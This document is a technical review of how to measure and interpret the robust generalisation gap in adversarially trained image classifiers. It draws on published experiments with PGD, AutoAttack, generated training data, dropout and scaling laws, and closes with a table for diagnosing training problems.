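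*SORA* (2026) notes that catastrophic overfitting is more common in single-step training, but multi-step training can have a milder version of the same weakness. In *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared a network's loss under the training attack with its loss under a stronger attack. For FGSM training, the difference jumped at pass 21, when accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 44.36% to zero. For PGD-5 training, the difference between the PGD-5 and PGD-20 losses kept growing as training went on. Training accuracy under PGD-5 would increasingly overstate the network's robustness, even on its own training images.

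Li and colleagues concluded that weak training attacks, which they call "perturbation underfitting", are the main cause of falling robustness in adversarial training generally. Running a strong attack on both the training and test sets can help to test this for a particular network. If robust accuracy falls on both sets, the training attack was too weak. If it keeps rising on the training set while it falls on the test set, the network has overfitted to the training images.

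### AutoAugment and a negative best-to-final drop

A developer who uses PGD to choose between saved copies of a network can also pick the wrong one. Li and Spratling tracked robust test accuracy with PGD-10, picked the copy with the highest score as the "best", and then measured the best and last copies with AutoAttack. For the narrow network trained with AutoAugment, the "best" copy scored 42.62% and the last copy 43.28%, a best-to-final drop of −0.66 points.

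A true best checkpoint cannot be less robust than the last one under the attack used to select it. Here, PGD-10 overestimated the robustness of the selected checkpoint by more than that of the last one. The reversal is small but probably not just noise, since the figures are averages over three runs with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.12 points.

This drop differs from the robust generalisation gap, since both of its figures come from test images. They are easy to confuse because Li and Spratling call the drop a "gap" and describe it as negative. Stutz and colleagues, using a different design, measured the generalisation gap of a network trained with AutoAugment and cutout. It was +6.7 points under PGD and +6.1 under AutoAttack, even though they say that AutoAugment usually keeps training from converging.

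### Training and test data from different sources

Sometimes the training images are harder to classify than the test images. They may be of lower quality, or an automatic system may have labelled some of them wrongly. The gap can then be negative even when the same attack is run on both sets. To check for this, the developer needs a third set of images from the same source as the training data but never used in training.

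In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues used such a set to explain a large loss of robustness. They made an altered version of CIFAR-10 meant to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network relies on. For each image, they started from random noise or an unrelated image and adjusted it until the network's internal representation of it nearly matched that of the original. They then trained a new network on the altered images without attacks and tested it against attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 0.25.

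| Images under attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Difference from the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered training images | 77.33 | |
| Altered test images, unseen in training | 62.49 | 14.84 |
| Original test images | 48.27 | 14.22 |

The first difference is a generalisation gap, because both sets were altered in the same way. The second is the effect of the change in the data. Without the middle row, a reader might attribute all 29.06 points to overfitting, although nearly half come from that change.

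These figures illustrate the method, but they don't show what to expect from adversarial training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the experiment with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The network trained on altered images had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

The same subtraction works when the overall difference is negative. Suppose a network scores 50% on a poorly photographed training set, 46% on held-out images from the same collection, and 55% on a cleaner test set. The overall difference of −5 points is the sum of a generalisation gap of +4 and a shift of −9.

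### Chance

Test accuracy depends on which images happened to end up in the test set. For n images and a true robust accuracy of p, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 10,000 images and an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.005, or about 1 percentage point in either direction. A matched gap of −0.5 points is therefore compatible with a true gap of zero or slightly above, while a gap of −10 points is far too large to be sampling error.

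The margin of error grows quickly as the sample shrinks. If a developer saves time by attacking only 1,000 training images, the margin is about 3.1 points for robust training accuracy and about 3.3 points for the gap, which also includes the test set's sampling error.

Robust accuracy also varies when a network is retrained. Most of Li and Spratling's standard deviations between runs were below 0.7 points, but one was 1.1. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), which compares ways of predicting how well networks generalise, leaves out groups of experiments where too many of the differences are smaller than the sampling noise. A gap of a point or less deserves similar caution.

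### Published gaps and the case for over-regularisation

Published examples of a negative matched gap in an adversarially trained network are hard to find. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, the gaps under PGD-10 range from 1.21 to 19.72 points. Stutz and colleagues attacked eight published networks trained with early stopping, using both training and test images, and found gaps under PGD of 9.5 to 27.0 points.

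A small gap in loss can also be misleading. One of those eight networks had a robust loss of 1.91 on the training set and 1.98 on the test set, but its gap in robust accuracy was 16.1 points.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) contains the nearest thing to a published negative gap, in its results for linear classifiers of handwritten digits. The classifier trained without attacks scored 13.69% on attacked training images and 14.95% on attacked test images, a gap of −1.26 percentage points. The adversarially trained classifier had a gap of +1.40 points. But the table of results may contain an error, because it lists a higher accuracy for the adversarially trained classifier on attacked test images (74.65%) than on clean ones (70.05%). That should be impossible under a worst-case attack, since the attacker can leave an image unchanged.

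Papers that interpret a negative gap as over-regularisation are equally hard to find. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) calls some of the networks that Rice and colleagues trained "over-regularized", but because of their low robustness and accuracy, not the sign of a gap.

It is still reasonable to interpret a negative gap as a sign of over-regularisation. If a network is no more accurate on its training images than on new ones, memorisation is giving it little advantage on the training set. More of the same regularisation is unlikely to help, because there is no gap left to close. Weaker regularisation might let the network learn more from its data.

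The best support comes from certified training, a related method that aims for networks that provably resist every permitted change. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), adding at least a million generated images mostly eliminated the gap between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Removing regularisation such as dropout then improved results further. The small gap was a sign that the dropout had become unnecessary.

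In that case, though, extra data had closed the gap, and the evidence of too much regularisation came from retraining without it. A network that is too small or has not trained for long enough can also have a gap near zero. A negative logged gap is even weaker evidence of too much regularisation, because the matched gap may be clearly positive, as in the label-noise example.

### How to measure a matched gap

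1. Save one set of weights and use it for every measurement. Record whether these are the latest weights or a running average.
2. Put the network in testing mode, which switches off dropout and makes batch normalisation use its stored averages. Load the training and test images without random augmentation and with their original labels.
3. Choose an attack with at least ten steps, and fix the perturbation limit, step size and number of restarts. Compute new perturbations for both sets.
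4. Attack the whole test set and either the whole training set or a random sample of at least 10,000 training images. Subtract test accuracy from training accuracy, and report both figures along with the gap. With 10,000 images from each set and accuracies near 50%, the margin of error on the gap is about 1.4 points.
5. Repeat the measurement with AutoAttack on both sets. If either accuracy falls sharply, the first attack was too weak to give a reliable gap.
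6. If the training and test data come from different sources, attack held-out images from the training source as well, and separate the generalisation gap from the shift.
7. If the matched gap differs from the logged one, restore augmentation, dropout and the other training conditions one at a time on the same weights to find the cause.
8. If the gap is within a point or two of zero, train the network again with at least two other random seeds before interpreting its sign.

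## What the gap predicts about a model and the next change to make

The gap mainly reflects how closely a network fits its training set. It can also help predict how much a network will gain from more data. It does not show how much regularisation is best, because that depends on the amount of data, the size of the network and the length of training.

### A comparison of 1,344 networks

Kim and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked each one with PGD-10 on both the training and test sets, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. They varied eight settings:

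- the network design (one ResNet and two Wide ResNets)
- the training method (ordinary training, PGD training, TRADES or MART)
- the number of attack steps in training (1 or 10)
- the optimiser (with or without AWP)
- the batch size (32 to 256)
- augmentation (none, or crops and flips)
- extra data (with or without)
- early stopping (with or without)

The total matches the number of compatible combinations, which would mean that 192 of the networks had no adversarial training at all.

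The gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some networks reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but none exceeded 65% on the test set, so every network with a perfect training score had a gap of at least 35 points.

Kim and colleagues then looked for quantities that rise or fall with the gap, using Kendall's rank correlation. This takes every possible pair of networks and checks whether the one with the higher value of some quantity also has the larger gap:

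$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The rank correlation τ is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It was −0.78 between the average cross-entropy on attacked training images and the gap. If there were no ties, the network with the lower training loss under attack had the larger gap in about 89% of pairs. The loss on unaltered training images was a much weaker guide to the gap, with a τ of −0.23.

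Much of this correlation follows from the definition of the gap. A lower training loss under attack usually means higher robust training accuracy, which widens the gap unless robust test accuracy rises as much. The correlation alone doesn't show that fitting the training data closely makes a network less robust on new images.

The networks that were most robust on test images had training losses under attack between about 0.5 and 1.0. If every image had the same loss, a loss of 0.5 would mean that the network gave the correct label a probability of 61%, and a loss of 1.0 would mean 37%. Guessing evenly among ten categories gives a loss of 2.3, so these networks had learned a lot from their training images without fitting them perfectly. Kim and colleagues conclude that lowering the training loss past a certain point may harm robustness on new data.

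However, that range is not a target for training. A network could reach a loss of 0.7 because it is small, training stopped early, or it had extra data, and its test accuracy would probably differ in each case.

The correlation was also weaker among networks trained by the same method, averaging −0.58 across the four methods with a standard deviation of 0.39. This is probably because networks trained without attacks misclassify almost every attacked image in both sets. They have a very high loss and a gap near zero, which strengthens the overall correlation but is unrelated to overfitting in adversarial training.

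A developer usually compares two networks that differ in one setting. Kim and colleagues compared networks that differed only in early stopping and found an average τ of −0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.72. Each pair scores −1, 0 or 1, so these figures imply that the network with the lower training loss had the larger gap in about 72% of pairs and the smaller gap in about 14%, and that the rest were ties.

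Among networks with nearly equal training loss, the best predictor of the gap, of the measures tested, was the size of the loss gradient with respect to the image (τ = −0.35). Networks with larger gradients tended to have smaller gaps. A common measure of how sharply the loss rises when the weights change had a τ of only −0.12. Once the training loss is known, the training set provides little further information about the gap.

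The study did not vary the strength of weight decay or augmentation, so it cannot show how large the gap is at the best strength of either, or whether networks with a gap near zero were over-regularised.

### Extra and generated images

More data can shrink the gap without the drawbacks of heavier regularisation. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* compares CIFAR-10 training with and without 500,000 additional photographs labelled by a classifier. Robust overfitting began soon after the learning rate fell, but disappeared when the extra photographs were added. Weight averaging helped in both cases.

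When more photographs aren't available, generated images can make networks more robust. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues showed this in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), using image generators trained only on the original training set. Even random, unrealistic images could help.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer generator, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture step by step, and varied the number of images. It trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet with TRADES for 400 passes. Each pass used 50,000 images regardless of how many were available, so a larger collection added variety without adding training.

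| Generated images | Robust test accuracy of selected copy (%) | Robust test accuracy of last copy (%) | Best-to-final drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 | 9.08 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 5.43 |
| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 | −0.15 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.02 |

These are AutoAttack results. The selected copy had the highest accuracy under 40-step PGD on validation images, so the last copy can do slightly better on the test set.

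As the number of generated images grew, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose, and both changes shrank the gap. Excessive regularisation also shrinks the gap, but it lowers test accuracy.

Wang and colleagues put the final gap without generated images at nearly 60 points. This is inconsistent with the 46.47% test accuracy in their table for the last copy under 40-step PGD. Training accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gap could be at most 53.5 points, though it is very large by either figure.

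Image quality also matters. With a million images generated in five diffusion steps, robust accuracy was 57.78%, compared with 63.35% for images generated in 20 steps. The five-step images resembled the original training set much less closely.

Researchers disagree about why generated images help. Wang and colleagues suggest that some are hard to classify under attack, and that the network benefits from this. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) study certified training, where networks must be provably robust. They think generated images help because they are easier on average, so hard examples take up less of the network's training. As evidence, they report that training accuracy rose faster on generated images.

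Both could be right, since the methods and generators differ. Training on separate sets of easy and hard generated images would be a more direct test. If generated images are easier than the originals, measuring training accuracy on both together will make the gap look too large, so a developer should attack the original and generated images separately.

### Longer training

Extra data also changes how long a network should train. Wang and colleagues trained the same type of network for different numbers of passes, using either no generated images or 20 million.

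| Generated images | Passes | Selected copy, robust test accuracy (%) | Last copy, robust test accuracy (%) | Last minus selected (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 54.57 | 44.89 | −9.68 |
| None | 800 | 53.13 | 44.58 | −8.55 |
| 20 million | 400 | 63.69 | 63.84 | +0.15 |
| 20 million | 800 | 65.66 | 65.63 | −0.03 |
| 20 million | 1,200 | 66.31 | 66.60 | +0.29 |
| 20 million | 1,600 | 67.14 | 67.10 | −0.04 |
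| 20 million | 2,000 | 67.22 | 67.17 | −0.05 |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31 | 67.30 | −0.01 |

The paper calls the last column "Diff" and interprets a positive value as robust underfitting. Both accuracies come from the test set, so "Diff" is the best-to-final drop with its sign reversed, not a robust generalisation gap. (The paper prints +0.03 for the 800-pass run with generated images, but the difference between the accuracies is −0.03.)

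The positive values are also too small to show underfitting. The largest in the table is 0.29 points, and robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12 points when Wang and colleagues trained a similar network five times. A checkpoint chosen on validation images can easily score 0.29 points below the best checkpoint on the test set.

The accuracies are better evidence than the gap. With generated images, the last copy's accuracy rose by 3.5 points between 400 and 2,400 passes, so the 400-pass network had not trained for long enough. Most of that gain came before pass 1,600. Without generated images, doubling the length of training made the selected copy 1.4 points less robust. A developer who chose a short run for the original data would therefore need to try longer runs after adding generated images.

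### Predicting the gain from generated images

A large gap before adding data may be a sign that more data will help. The best evidence for this comes from certified training, not adversarial training. In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) studied networks designed to limit how fast their output can change as the image changes. If the top label's score is far enough ahead of the next one, a short calculation proves that no permitted change to the image can change the label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which this proof succeeds.

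Researchers trained four model designs with and without generated images and compared the change in certified accuracy with the generalisation gap. They measured this gap as the difference between training and test accuracy on clean images, so it is not the robust generalisation gap.

An earlier version of the paper, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, compares the gain from adding images with the network's gap before they were added. It reports a "considerable correlation" but gives no coefficient. Straight lines fitted to the results for each design had similar slopes but different intercepts. The gap could therefore help predict which version of one design would gain most, but two designs with equal gaps could gain different amounts.

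The conference version instead compares the gain with how much the gap shrank after adding generated images. It again reports a considerable correlation, though the slope for one design differs from the others. This comparison is less useful for planning because a developer has to retrain the network to find out how much the gap shrinks. Altstidl and colleagues still conclude that the networks with the largest original gaps gained most.

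### Why the best amount of regularisation changes

SortNet, one of the four designs, normally uses heavy dropout. Altstidl and colleagues also trained it without dropout, for 3,000 and 6,000 passes. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Passes | Generated images | With dropout (%) | Without dropout (%) | Effect of removing dropout (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
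| 3,000 | None | 39.72 | 37.44 | −2.28 |
| 3,000 | 1 million | 41.23 | 41.51 | +0.28 |
| 3,000 | 5 million | 40.35 | 41.71 | +1.36 |
| 3,000 | 10 million | 41.32 | 41.41 | +0.09 |
| 6,000 | None | 39.05 | 36.50 | −2.55 |
| 6,000 | 1 million | 40.70 | 41.76 | +1.06 |
| 6,000 | 5 million | 40.23 | 41.52 | +1.29 |
| 6,000 | 10 million | 40.65 | 41.78 | +1.13 |

Removing dropout hurt the network when it trained on only the original data, but helped when it trained with generated images. The best result with generated images rose from 41.32% to 41.78%. That increase alone is weak evidence, because Altstidl and colleagues ran each setting once and say a new random seed or another small adjustment can change the result by 0.5 to 1 point. But removing dropout helped in all six comparisons with generated images, by 0.9 points on average.

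Dropout makes it harder for a network to memorise particular images, but also harder to fit the training set. With 50,000 images, the benefit of less memorisation outweighed the poorer fit. Generated images also discourage memorisation, since the network sees each image less often. Once these were added, dropout had less memorisation to prevent but still made the fit worse.

After 3,000 training passes without generated images, the clean gap was 4.16 points with dropout and 12.89 without it. A developer who read the smaller gap as over-regularisation and removed dropout would have lost 2.28 points of certified accuracy. The model with the larger gap did gain more from generated images, 4.27 points compared with 1.60. Dropout was therefore useful with the original data but too strong with the larger set, for the same network design.

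Adversarial training shows a similar pattern with augmentation. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* reports that, without extra data or weight averaging, padding and cropping raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 53.66%. But increasing the strength of mixup took the network from robust overfitting to underfitting.

When Wang and colleagues trained with a million generated images, augmentation beyond simple crops and flips stopped helping. The five stronger schemes they tried, including the one Li and Spratling designed for adversarial training, gave robust accuracies of 62.81% to 63.30%, compared with 63.35% for crops and flips. Some of these differences are too small to matter. Raising the TRADES coefficient above 5 did not help either.

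Some results from certified training may not carry over to adversarial training. Altstidl and colleagues found little benefit beyond a million generated images, whereas Gowal and colleagues gained about 2.5 points in adversarial training by going from one million to 100 million. The certified networks also lost less than half a point between their best and last checkpoints, so they had almost no robust overfitting for the extra data to reduce.

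Even within certified training, the benefit of more data is unsettled. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review, cites a CIFAR-10 experiment in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues say that the leading certified methods tend to underfit more than they overfit, so over-regularisation is a more likely problem there than in adversarial training on a small dataset.

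### Network size, data and training length together

Once a network has millions of generated images, its gap may be small whatever is holding it back. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of Wide ResNet on up to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula for the test loss. If the generated images were as good as real ones, the formula would be

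$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of weights in the network and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss from having too small a network and the second the loss from having too little data. E is what would remain with an unlimited supply of both, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The test loss here is the TRADES loss.

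In these experiments, the networks trained on almost every generated image only once. A network has little chance to memorise an image it trains on once, so its gap should be small even if it has far too few weights. A developer therefore could not tell from a gap near zero whether to enlarge the network, add data or weaken regularisation.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to help choose between these options. According to the formula, the previous record holder, a network with 267 million weights trained by Wang and colleagues, was too large for the computing used to train it. With the same amount of computing, a network with 79 million weights and more training data reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point more than the larger network. With more computing, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%.

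Model size and training length can also be tested separately. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) did this with two vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated images.

| Network | Passes | Robust test accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller transformer | 2,000 | 71.31 |
| Larger transformer | 2,000 | 72.17 |
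| Smaller transformer | 6,000 | 72.52 |
| Larger transformer | 10,000 | 74.97 |

The larger network added 0.9 points, and three times as much training added 1.2. Combining the larger network with even longer training added 3.7. Wu and colleagues always used the final checkpoint, without early stopping, so robust overfitting evidently did not ruin the longest run.

The transformers also needed different settings from Wide ResNets. The best TRADES coefficient was 3, whereas Wang and colleagues found 5 best for a Wide ResNet, though the transformer's results with 3 and 5 differed by only 0.3 points. The best share of generated images in training was 90%, compared with 80% for Wide ResNets. When Wu and colleagues trained the smaller transformer for 1,000 passes on the original images alone, its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9%, compared with 73.8% with the best mix.

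The highest robust accuracies reported for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are now about 74% to 75%, but sources from 2026 disagree on which model is best. *Lipschitz Thinking* gives Bartoldson and colleagues' result as the best, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists it first on RobustBench. Bunzel names MeanSparse, with 75.28%, as the most robust network on the same leaderboard.

### When low training accuracy has no remedy

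Some attacked images may no longer show what their label says, so a low robust training accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the network could fit its data better. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified before or after the attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.

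By this standard, 727 of the images were invalid. Some showed no clear object, and others seemed to show an object from the wrong category. Without them, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% instead of 73.71%. The number of invalid images is uncertain because the study was small and the researchers acted as the judges.

Preliminary results suggest that attacks during training also create such images. No change in regularisation would teach a network to label them correctly for the right reason, and a network that fit them might only have memorised them. Some of the shortfall in training accuracy may therefore be unavoidable. The fitted formula also implies that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% even with unlimited resources, which is close to the 90.46% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people on the same attacked images.

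### Choosing the next experiment

Training accuracy and the gap together narrow down the possible problems. High and low training accuracy here are relative to what a similar network can reach on the same task with little regularisation. A robust training accuracy of 65% would be low on handwritten digits but might be quite good for a CIFAR-10 network trained on many generated images.

Low training accuracy with a gap near zero is the combination most likely to suggest over-regularisation, but it can have other causes. In the CIFAR-10 log from Rice and colleagues, for example, the gap was almost zero just before the learning rate dropped. A few more epochs at the lower rate made the network much more robust, with weight decay and augmentation unchanged.

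High training accuracy with a small gap is the goal, and PGD training on handwritten digits comes close to it. On a harder task such as CIFAR-10, this result would be surprising enough to justify checking the attack and the data before trusting it.

The table assumes a matched gap. Each experiment should change one thing at a time and compare robust accuracy on validation images.

| Training accuracy | Matched gap | Likely diagnosis | Rival explanation | Experiment to decide |
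|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The network has memorised training images, and this has made it less robust on new ones | The memorisation is harmless, and the network is already as robust as the available data allows | Test earlier copies of the network. Then retrain with stronger regularisation and, separately, with generated images. Harmful memorisation is likely if an earlier copy or the more regularised network is more robust |
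| High | Near zero | The network has learned features that work on new images | The attack is too weak, or the test set contains near-copies of training images | Run AutoAttack on both sets, remove any near-copies and measure the gap again |
| Low | Large | The task is hard and the training set too small, so the network fits only some images and partly by memorising them | The test images come from a harder source than the training images | Attack held-out images from the training source. If the gap remains, retrain with more data |
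| Low | Near zero | The network underfits because regularisation is too strong | The network is too small, training was too short, or many attacked images no longer match their labels | Weaken regularisation, enlarge the network and lengthen training in separate runs. The network was over-regularised if weaker regularisation raises validation accuracy. If nothing helps, inspect the attacked images |
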